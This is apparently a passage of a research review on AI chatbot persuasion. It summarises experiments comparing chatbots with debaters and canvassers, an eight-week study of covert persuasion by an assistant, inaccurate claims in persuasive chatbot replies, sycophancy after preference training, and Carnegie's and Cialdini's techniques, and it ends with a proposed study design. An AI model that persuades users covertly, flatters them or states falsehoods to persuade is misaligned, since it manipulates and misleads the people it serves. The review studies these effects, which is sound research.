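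Experiments on conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. *Just the facts* describes eight versions of a GPT-4 chatbot that tried to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy beliefs. The chatbot still worked when it was brief, when it told people that it wanted to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without using counterevidence. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab that the chatbot was polite and built a lot of rapport, so his team instructed it to stop doing that and just present the facts. He said this worked "just as well", though he suspected that an outright rude chatbot would do worse.

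The chatbots' claims were often wrong, however. An automatic checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims in the political conversations as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the chatbot moved people by 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation. Almost 30% of these claims were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

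The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary facts prompt. A chatbot that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones that support its case.

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least (16.2 points). A prompt that let the chatbot mix techniques, including emotional appeals and help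 with making a concrete plan, increased it the most (23.7 points). Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

Across the models and prompts, the researchers found no correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a chatbot that asks sympathisers to act does not need to change their minds first, so rapport might help more with them than with opponents.

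### Against debaters and canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which current models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. People skilled at persuasion are a harder test than advertisements, because they can answer objections and may be better at winning trust.

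The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran that test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). Members of the public had a typed conversation about a British policy with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later round, 43 of them also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

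| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers therefore slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its conversations still lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per turn than an AI writing at their pace.

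People also rated the slowed AI 6 to 7 points lower out of 100 on how much they enjoyed talking to it and how understood they felt. They rated its arguments and how much they had learned almost 12 points lower. These results fit the idea that information caused most of the persuasion, but they don't rule out some contribution from liking the AI. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

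People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong (correlation of 0.05).

In the final experiment, canvassers from the same firm asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including how empathetic and enjoyable to talk to it was. These ratings may only reflect that people felt convinced, so they don't clearly show that being liked helped the AI persuade them.

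Most of the change did not last. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Warmth, praise and small talk

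Yazan and colleagues varied how likeable a chatbot was while keeping its arguments the same, which none of the studies above set out to do. They had 407 people in Britain read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' advice. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Some versions also related the arguments to the person's job, studies or hobbies.

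The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. With both, the assistant persuaded people about as well as the plain one. The researchers suggest that emojis and praise may have made the assistant seem less competent, or revealed that it was meant to persuade.

These differences only just reached statistical significance, and those for warmth and personal references alone no longer did once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. People's budget choices did not depend on the assistant's manner. With every version, more than half of those who had first sided with the experts changed sides. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an AI does not need warmth to persuade, and weaker evidence that warmth makes it less persuasive. However, it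 tested a superficial kind of warmth, on an issue in which people had no personal stake.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, a charity experiment with 360 people, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. A gloomy account of a cause may move people even if they don't enjoy hearing it. However, the chatbots' overall personalities had no significant effect on donations, and people who trusted their chatbot more were more generous. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot changed people's moral judgements although they found it no more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot. Only 53 people rated the two, so the study could have missed a modest difference in liking.

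Few studies have tested whether building rapport beforehand makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some people had an icebreaker chat before a conversation about eating habits. In that conversation, a second AI played someone who was also hearing the arguments. When the second AI was persuaded, people who had had the icebreaker changed their attitudes more than those who had not. But they did not change significantly more than a control group with no second AI, so the icebreaker may only have reduced the awkwardness of the set-up.

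### Eight weeks of covert argument

Outside an experiment, a company might prefer that people not notice its chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive when they disclose that they are trying to persuade, although disclosure did not prevent persuasion in the conspiracy experiment. A chatbot that people already use and trust seems well placed to persuade them covertly.

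Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. During the first four weeks, while users got used to the assistant, their trust in it rose slightly. It tried to persuade people in this period only during a short trial in the third week, when it presented social media favourably to some of them. The researchers then randomly divided the users into three groups. For one group of 1,422 users, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the normal assistant, but at the end, users in one of these groups each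 had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects amount to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was barely statistically significant across the full set of questions, and it could easily have been zero on that proposal alone.

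The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the earlier British study, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times the covert effect.

One reason for the weak result is that the assistant rarely raised the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it wrote a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't present the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

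The covert arguments moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, because they chose one on which few people hold firm views. But they changed only the assistant's instructions. A company that also trained its model to persuade, or let it argue more forcefully, might change users' minds more, though users would be more likely to notice.

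### Changing a view and keeping a user

A chatbot can persuade someone of a view without persuading them to stay. For example, a user may hear a good argument about rents, change their mind and close the app. A chatbot can also keep people in the conversation without offering them any evidence, as the farewell lines in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* did.

The two aims also lead to different training. Suppose a user says that new housing won't bring down rents, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One cites three cities where rents fell after a building boom, and the other asks what the user's own landlord is like. A reward model for persuasion would probably score the first higher, while one trained like Chai's might well score the second higher because it is easier to answer.

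None of these studies measured how often people chose to return to a chatbot that openly argued with them. The covert experiment came closest. Over eight weeks, people with the covertly persuasive assistant sent about as many messages as people with the normal one. They were slightly more likely to feel it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The message count is weak evidence because the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. But nothing here suggests that persuasion made people use the assistant more.

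People may like open persuasion even less than covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a covert argument and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. They scored both replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences between replies. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply also mentioned basic income. Training a chatbot on users' approval would therefore probably make it argue openly less often.

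However, an argument doesn't necessarily drive people away. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. In the contest with the debaters, even the slowed-down AI kept people in conversation longer than the coached debaters did. But the AI and the debaters were both trying to persuade, so this result is better evidence about the effect of talking to an AI than about the effect of hearing an argument. A chatbot that was equally informative but took no side might have kept people just as long.

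Being liked could still help a chatbot persuade people indirectly, by bringing them back and giving it more opportunities. The covert experiment offers only limited support for this. Users were ranked by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations had offered. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not change any more. The effect on opinions was somewhat larger among users who had used the assistant most before the covert arguments began, but most of the differences between such groups were small enough to be due to chance.

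## What Carnegie and Cialdini advise, and how far AI text follows it

Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936) is based on the idea that people are easier to persuade once they like you. It draws on courses he had taught to business people in New York since 1912. Researchers who look for persuasion techniques in AI text have mostly used a later book, Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984). The two books differ enough that a chatbot can follow one closely and largely ignore the other.

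### Carnegie's thirty rules

The original edition of Carnegie's book has six parts. The first four contain thirty rules: three for handling people in general, six for making them like you, twelve for winning them to your way of thinking and nine for changing them without causing offence. Part Five analyses successful letters, and Part Six gives seven rules for a happy marriage, starting with "Don't nag". The publisher dropped the last two parts in 1981.

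Carnegie's three general rules are not to criticise, condemn or complain, to give honest and sincere appreciation, and to arouse in the other person an eager want. He thought most people crave a feeling of importance but seldom get it, because the people around them are preoccupied with wanting it themselves.

To be liked, he advises readers to do six things:

1. Become genuinely interested in other people.
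2. Smile.
3. Remember people's names.
4. Listen, and encourage others to talk about themselves.
5. Talk about what interests the other person.
6. Make the other person feel important, and do it sincerely.

Each rule comes with stories, some of which the economist Bryan Caplan retells in a series for Econlib. In one, a banker named Charles Walters needs information from a company president who won't talk. Walters learns that the president collects stamps for his son and comes back the next day with some, and the president is delighted to see him. In another, the New York Telephone Company sends a man to deal with a furious customer. The man listens through three visits without mentioning why he came, and on the fourth the customer pays his bills and withdraws his complaints.

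The first of Carnegie's twelve rules for winning people over is to avoid arguments. He also advises readers never to tell anyone "you're wrong", to admit their own mistakes quickly, and to open with questions that the other person will answer with a yes. They should let the other person do most of the talking and feel that the idea was theirs. The remaining rules recommend being friendly and sympathetic, seeing the other side, appealing to noble motives, dramatizing ideas and, if all else fails, issuing a challenge.

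Carnegie allows criticism, but in Part Four he recommends starting with praise, pointing out mistakes indirectly and letting people save face. The warm, candid reply about the phone cases roughly follows this advice by praising the user's nerve before saying that three sales to friends prove little.

### Sincere appreciation and flattery

Carnegie insists that he is not recommending flattery. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide to *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, he says that appreciation is sincere and unselfish and comes "from the heart out", unlike flattery, which comes "from the teeth out". He tells readers to look for and mention a person's real good points. He expects flattery to fail because people notice when admiration isn't genuine.

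This distinction depends on what the speaker feels, and Carnegie's advice blurs it. He says that an insincere grin fools nobody, but tells readers who don't feel like smiling to force themselves. He recommends a smile that "will bring a good price in the marketplace". According to Tom Butler-Bowdon's introduction to a 2026 edition, Carnegie had learned as a travelling salesman that smiles worked, even though he felt much of the time that he was acting. The novelist Sinclair Lewis accused him of teaching people to "smile and bob" and feign interest in others' hobbies to get things out of them.

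Caplan defends Carnegie by arguing that trying to be interested is different from pretending, and that the effort can lead to real interest. But in another Econlib post, he admits that Carnegie encourages confirmation bias. A reader who has to find something good in everyone will keep looking until they do, which is pleasant but a poor way to assess people.

Sincerity is even less useful as a test for chatbots, because nobody can check whether a language model's compliment is sincere. It is easier to check whether the compliment is deserved, as the definition of sycophancy requires. The two tests can give different answers. A friend who believes the phone cases will sell is not a flatterer in Carnegie's sense, but the friend's praise is still unwarranted. Praise for the brushwork may be deserved even when it comes from someone who wants a favour.

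Even deserved praise can mislead if it leaves something out. Suppose the chatbot praises the user's brushwork, which is good, but doesn't mention the three sales. Carnegie could call that honest appreciation, but a user deciding whether to resign on Friday would be worse off.

### Where the two books get their evidence

Carnegie and a hired researcher read many sources for the book, including more than a hundred biographies of Theodore Roosevelt, and Carnegie interviewed scores of successful people. He also told his students to try the rules and report back to the class. He called this the first laboratory of human relationships. One employer told the class that he had turned his 314 employees from enemies into friends.

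Carnegie's laboratory provided weak evidence, because nobody followed a comparison group and people whose attempts had failed had less reason to stand up and say so. Caplan complains that Carnegie's anecdotes always support his claims. Butler-Bowdon also reports that, years before the book, Carnegie had to retract articles promoting his courses because they described people who did not exist. This is a reason to be careful with the stories in the book, though it doesn't prove that he invented any of them.

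One of Caplan's readers suggested a better test, which would randomly assign 500 people to read the book and discuss it in groups, 500 to receive only the book and 500 to do neither, then compare how they were doing after one year and after five. Another reader, who described herself as naturally warm and full of praise, wrote that people enjoyed her company but did not listen to her more or give her more influence. Hers is only one case, but it raises a fair objection to Carnegie, who spends many pages on how to be liked and largely assumes that influence will follow.

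The psychologist Cialdini drew on experiments and on what he saw while training alongside salespeople and fundraisers. He mainly argues that people have too much information to weigh, so they rely on shortcuts that usually work but that others can exploit. He first described six principles of influence and later added a seventh, unity. The examples below are invented and use the same user with the phone cases.

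| Principle | Why people comply | What a chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They want to return a favour | "I've drafted your business plan for free. Will you try the paid version?" |
| Commitment and consistency | They want to act in line with what they have said or done | "You told me security matters to you, so keep the job for now." |
| Social proof | Others do the same | "Most people who start a craft business keep their job at first." |
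| Authority | An expert recommends it | "Financial advisers suggest six months of savings." |
| Liking | They like the person asking | "You're so thoughtful. I'd hate to see you rush this." |
| Scarcity | The chance may disappear | "This discount ends tonight." |
| Unity | They belong to the same group | "We makers have to look out for each other." |

Carnegie wants readers to use his rules, while Cialdini also teaches them to recognise his principles and resist them. The books also disagree about how much liking matters. Carnegie makes almost everything depend on it, but Cialdini treats it as one of several principles and says people can comply without it. He describes an experiment by Dennis Regan in which people bought about twice as many raffle tickets from a man if he had brought them an unrequested Coke. Among those who had received the Coke, liking him made no difference to how many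 tickets they bought.

Cialdini's work suggests another explanation for some of Carnegie's stories. Carnegie uses the stamp story to show the value of taking an interest in people, but Walters also brought a gift, and the president may simply have felt he owed Walters something.

### What happens when people follow single rules

Psychologists have tested several of Carnegie's rules separately, usually without setting out to test Carnegie. Asking questions has done well in these tests. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) paired people for 15-minute online chats and told some to ask at least nine questions and others at most four. People liked the frequent askers more, and follow-up questions helped most. In speed-dating data, people who asked one more question on each date received about one more offer of a second date per twenty dates. The speed daters were not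 randomly assigned to ask questions, so those who asked more may also have been more appealing in other ways. People who only read the conversations preferred those who answered questions to those who asked them, so asking questions may mainly appeal to the person being asked.

The evidence on using people's names is mixed. Howard, Gengler and Jain (1995), in *What's in a Name?*, found that students were more likely to buy cookies from a professor who had remembered their name, apparently because they took it as a compliment. Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, found that putting recipients' names in the subject lines of marketing emails raised the share who opened them from 9.05% to 10.80% and the share who became sales leads from 0.39% to 0.51%. But Wattal, Telang and colleagues (2012) found that a different company's customers tended to react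 badly to emails that greeted them by name. People know that remembering a name takes some effort and that software inserts one automatically, which is closer to what a chatbot does.

Carnegie's claim that insincere praise fails is probably the weakest of his claims that psychologists have tested. In Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), people read a leaflet in which a clothes shop praised their sense of style. When they had time to think, they discounted the praise because the shop obviously wanted their money. But their automatic reactions to the shop stayed favourable, and predicted their later behaviour better than their considered opinions did.

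Flattery can work even when it comes from a machine. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Some believed the computer's praise reflected their performance, while others knew it did not. Both groups enjoyed the game more and thought better of the computer than people who got plain feedback. The study is small and dates from long before computers could hold a conversation, but it directly contradicts Carnegie, because the second group knew the praise meant nothing.

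Vonk (2002), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, found that targets of ingratiation judged the person doing it more kindly than onlookers did. The people who distrusted obsequious chatbots in the study by Rehani and colleagues were also onlookers.

Listening seems to improve relationships more than it helps people persuade. Kluger, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) combined 664 results from research on listening at work. The more people felt that someone listened to them, the better their relationship with that person (a correlation of 0.51) and their job performance (0.36). Most of this evidence can't show which came first, since people may also feel heard by colleagues they already like. In *Listen for a Change?* (2025), Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested persuasion directly, with about 1,500 people who had video conversations about unauthorised immigrants. Hearing a personal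 story made people less prejudiced for at least five weeks. When the persuader also listened attentively and without judgement, people thought better of the persuader but did not change their views any more. In the British chatbot experiments, listening first did not make the chatbots more persuasive either.

Carnegie's advice against arguing goes too far if it means that facts never change people's minds. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) showed more than 10,000 people corrections of politicians' claims on 52 subjects, and the corrections did not strengthen the false belief on any of them. But these corrections were aimed at politicians, and it is more painful to be told that you yourself are wrong. Carnegie's milder advice to respect the other person's opinion has better support. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) found that Wikipedia editors who acknowledged other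 views in their posts during disputes received fewer personal attacks, although this is little evidence that acknowledging other views changes minds.

### AI text coded with Cialdini's principles

Three studies have labelled AI text with the Cialdini principles it contains. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) examined messages from language models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They prompted each model to change someone's mind on subjects such as abortion or climate change, using either emotional or rational arguments. Four researchers read a random tenth of the messages, 517 in all, and counted a principle as present if at least three of them found it.

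Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 newer models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They asked for each model's thoughts but did not ask it to persuade. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). The team then took four replies at each score, 28 in all, and one author looked for Cialdini's principles in the passages that human raters had highlighted as affecting their own scores.

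| Principle | Messages written to persuade (517) | Replies about changing faith (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | 9 (32%) |
| Authority | 45.6% | 17 (61%) |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 23 (82%) |
| Liking | 27.1% | 7 (25%) |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | 0 |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 0 |

The first column describes what models do when asked to persuade. The type of argument requested made a large difference. Requests for emotional arguments produced more liking, commitment, social proof and scarcity, while requests for rational arguments mostly produced authority and social proof. The team also collected messages from a prompt that didn't specify a type of argument, but the judges did not code them. That prompt also asked the model to change someone's mind, so none of this text shows how a chatbot writes when a user simply wants help.

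Requiring at least three of the four judges to agree probably also made obvious techniques more likely to be counted than subtle ones. If each judge independently notices a subtle compliment 60% of the time, at least three will notice it 48% of the time. If each notices a reference to scientists 90% of the time, at least three will notice it 95% of the time. Liking may therefore have been more common than 27.1% suggests.

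The faith replies are closer to ordinary advice, but the sample was deliberately unrepresentative. Sixteen of the 28 replies had strong scores (1, 2, 6 or 7), which were much rarer among all the replies. Grok 4.20 stood out because more than 20% of its replies had strong scores for every religion. The coder also looked only at passages that the raters had already found encouraging or discouraging. So we can't conclude that 82% of religious advice from chatbots appeals to consistency.

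The labels were also so broad that counting them can't separate pressure from good advice. Israelsen and colleagues counted a suggestion to read scripture or attend a service as commitment, because a small step may lead to larger ones, and a suggestion to speak to a religious leader as authority. A sensible friend might suggest both. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned someone about the Jehovah's Witnesses' record of failed prophecies, the reply was labelled as consistency, social proof and authority, but that record is also evidence the user can check.

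The seven replies that used liking validated the user or showed empathy, and all were neutral or encouraging about the change of faith. They made up nearly half of the 16 replies, out of 28, that GPT-5.4 gave a score of at least 4. In this small sample, the models were pleasant when they went along with the user but not when they objected. Carnegie advises the opposite, since he thinks people need praise most when they are about to hear criticism. But the raters may have scored some replies as encouraging because they validated the user, so the scoring method may explain part of the pattern.

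The researchers say that finding these patterns "strongly suggests" that AI may be affecting people's decisions. The patterns suggest that this is possible, but the study did not measure any effect on users, and nobody in it read the replies while considering changing religion.

In the third study, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), AI agents tried to persuade other AI agents in a simulated social network, across 55 policy statements and 4,400 runs. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled the principles used in the persuaders' posts, and people who checked its labels judged 87.3% of them correct. This overall figure doesn't show whether some principles were harder to recognise than others.

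The OpenAI models relied most on commitment and social proof and hardly used reciprocity or scarcity. They used liking less when a second agent argued the other side. The classifier also labeled the plan each persuader made before writing a post. Only 72.7% of the principles in the plans appeared in the posts, so asking a model how it intends to persuade is a poor substitute for reading what it writes.

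*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports that by the second or third round, 94% of the other agents' messages used a principle that a persuader had already used, and interprets this as echoing. But there were only six principles, two of them very common, so many messages would match by chance. The figure needs a comparison with agents that had not seen the persuaders' posts.

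All three studies found little reciprocity or scarcity, but this may be due to their topics. An opinion on climate policy, for example, is hard to present as scarce. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used ChatGPT to label sentences from persuasive conversations under a different scheme. Appeals to scarcity made up 15% of the sentences in a scenario about a hotel, but only 2 of the 5,078 sentences in one about a donation. A chatbot that sells subscriptions might well use scarcity far more than these studies suggest.

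None of the three studies coded text that people wrote for the same task, so they can't show that AI uses any principle unusually often. A priest or a debater might score just as highly on commitment. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) uses a language model to label strategies in existing conversations in which people asked others to give to charity. Researchers could compare people with AI by applying the same labels to those conversations and to ones in which a chatbot makes the same request.

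### Nobody has coded chatbots against Carnegie's own rules

No published study appears to have coded chatbot text against Carnegie's rules. The Cialdini studies are a poor substitute, because the two lists match only in places:

| Carnegie's advice | Nearest principle in Cialdini |
|---|---|
| Give honest appreciation, smile, use names | Liking |
| Start with questions that get a yes | Commitment and consistency |
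| Listen, and let the other person do most of the talking | Liking, at most |
| Admit your own mistakes | None |
| Avoid arguments, and never say "you're wrong" | None |
| No rule | Social proof, authority, scarcity |

Social proof and authority were the two most common principles in the messages written to persuade, and none of Carnegie's rules recommends either. Liking, the principle closest to his book, appeared in only about a quarter of the texts in each of the first two studies. Judging by these labels, AI that is told to persuade relies more on citing surveys and experts than on Carnegie's methods.

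The labels also don't cover the rules that concern a whole conversation, because a rater can't tell from a single message whether a chatbot listens or lets the user do most of the talking. Current chatbots probably do badly at letting the user do most of the talking. The AI that beat the champion debaters wrote over five times as many words per reply as they did.

A search for Carnegie and chatbots mostly turns up articles that advise people to use his rules on the chatbot, for example by praising it or asking nicely, in the hope of better answers. Researchers have also tested whether ChatGPT responds differently to praise, blame and anger. Both concern how people treat chatbots, and a chatbot that responds well to praise may never praise its users.

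## A test of whether chatbots work as Carnegie's manual says

Since nobody seems to have coded chatbots against Carnegie's rules, what follows is a proposed design and not an account of a study. "Chatbots are like Carnegie" combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. The style claim: chatbots' replies follow Carnegie's rules more than ordinary polite speech does.
2. The training claim: chatbots follow the rules because of preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better.
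3. The engagement claim: people use a chatbot more when it follows the rules.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, chatbots might have learned the manners Carnegie recommends from polite characters in novels, while their users might come back because the answers are correct.

The design uses only Carnegie's six ways to be liked. Most of his other rules concern criticism and arguments, which don't come up in many conversations with a chatbot.

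### A codebook for the six rules

Raters can't check sincerity, so the codebook covers only what the words do. The examples are replies to the user who wants to quit on Friday and sell phone cases, whose message is now signed "Sam".

| Rule | The reply counts if it | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking (be interested in people) | asks about the person beyond what the answer requires | "How did you get into painting?" | "Which country are you in? The tax rules differ." |
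| Smiling | uses friendly words or symbols that add no information | "Lovely to hear from you!" | "Here are two things to consider." |
| Naming | uses the person's name | "That's a big step, Sam." | "That's a big step." |
| Listening | restates the person's own point or invites them to continue | "You've had enough of this job. Tell me more about that." | "Many people dislike their jobs." |
| Relating (talk about their interests) | ties the advice to something the person cares about | "Free Saturdays would give you time to paint." | "Start-up costs vary by industry." |
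| Praising (make them feel important) | credits the person with a quality or achievement | "It takes nerve to sell your own work." | "Three sales is a small sample." |

The "no" examples are ordinary replies that almost meet the rule, because raters need more help judging these than rude ones. If a reply contains praise, raters also record whether the facts support it. They would mark "it takes nerve" as warranted and "people clearly want these" as unwarranted.

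To judge listening over a whole conversation, the researchers should also measure what share of the words the user wrote.

### Chatbots and people answering the same messages

The researchers collect 200 messages of the kinds people send to chatbots, all signed with a name, and have several chatbots answer them without special instructions. They also pay people to answer the same messages. They tell some only to be polite and helpful, and ask others to read Carnegie's six rules first and try to follow them. If the people who read the rules don't score higher than those who didn't, the codebook is not measuring what it should.

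All replies are written to the same length, since a longer reply has more room for a compliment or a question. The raters should not be the people who wrote the codebook and should not know who or what wrote each reply. They will sometimes guess, so they record their guesses, and the researchers check whether the results hold for the replies the raters guessed wrong.

The raters also code every reply for Cialdini's principles, leaving out liking because it overlaps with Carnegie. Suppose the chatbots follow 52% of Carnegie's rules in an average reply and the polite writers 37%, a lead of 15 points. If the chatbots lead by only 2 points on Cialdini's principles, the match with Carnegie is fairly specific. If they lead by 15 points there too, they may simply use more of every technique. (These numbers are invented.)

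The style claim fails if the chatbots have no meaningful lead over the polite writers, or if their lead is just as large on Cialdini's list. "No meaningful lead" needs a definition before the coding starts, for example that the lead's whole margin of error lies below five points.

### Whether two raters see the same thing

Two raters who tick boxes at random will agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement:

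kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check 200 replies for praise:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 90 | 20 |
| First rater: no | 10 | 80 |

The two raters agree on 170 of the 200 replies, or 85%. The first rater says yes to 55% of the replies and the second to 50%. If they answered at random at these rates, they would both say yes to 27.5% of the replies (0.55 × 0.50) and both say no to 22.5% (0.45 × 0.50), so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

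A kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, calls its categories arbitrary. It is more useful to calculate kappa for each rule, rewrite any rule that raters keep disagreeing about, and test the new wording on fresh replies.

Kappa can be low for a rare feature even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose that, in 200 replies, both raters find a name in 5, neither finds one in 175, and each finds one in 10 where the other does not. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.28, because raters who say no this often would agree 86% of the time by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a simpler definition of chance, in which each rater tosses a fair coin, and under which the same ratings would score 0.80. The researchers should therefore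 choose a definition in advance and make sure the sample contains enough examples of each rule.

### When an AI can do the rating

People can code a thousand replies, but the engagement experiment below would produce tens of thousands of conversations. An AI rater could code these conversations if it first passes a test against human raters.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether an AI can replace a human labeller. At least three people label each item. The test then repeatedly replaces one of the human labels with the AI's and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, so a third person would need to label only half of the 200 replies.

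Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed the test in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. The results depended heavily on the task, so an AI rater that can recognise praise may still be bad at recognising listening. The researchers should also run the test separately on human and chatbot replies, because an AI rater that gives higher scores to text like its own would create a difference between the two where none exists.

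Researchers running this test should choose the AI rater and its prompt before they see any results. Otherwise, they could easily find a rater that confirms what they already believe about chatbots. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates that researchers who can pick any model and prompt could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of the cases it examined, and a right one in 98.9%.

### Before and after preference training

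Testing the training claim requires a model whose developer has released checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, is a good candidate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists public OLMo 3 checkpoints saved after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example replies, and after preference training. The preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to write the chosen one and less likely to write the rejected one.

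The fine-tuned checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint each answer the 200 messages several times, and blind raters apply the codebook to the answers. The pretrained checkpoint is less useful because it hasn't been trained to hold a conversation.

There is some reason to expect a difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage of training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains how to measure this rate by counting how often the model changes its answer to a factual question after a user disputes it.

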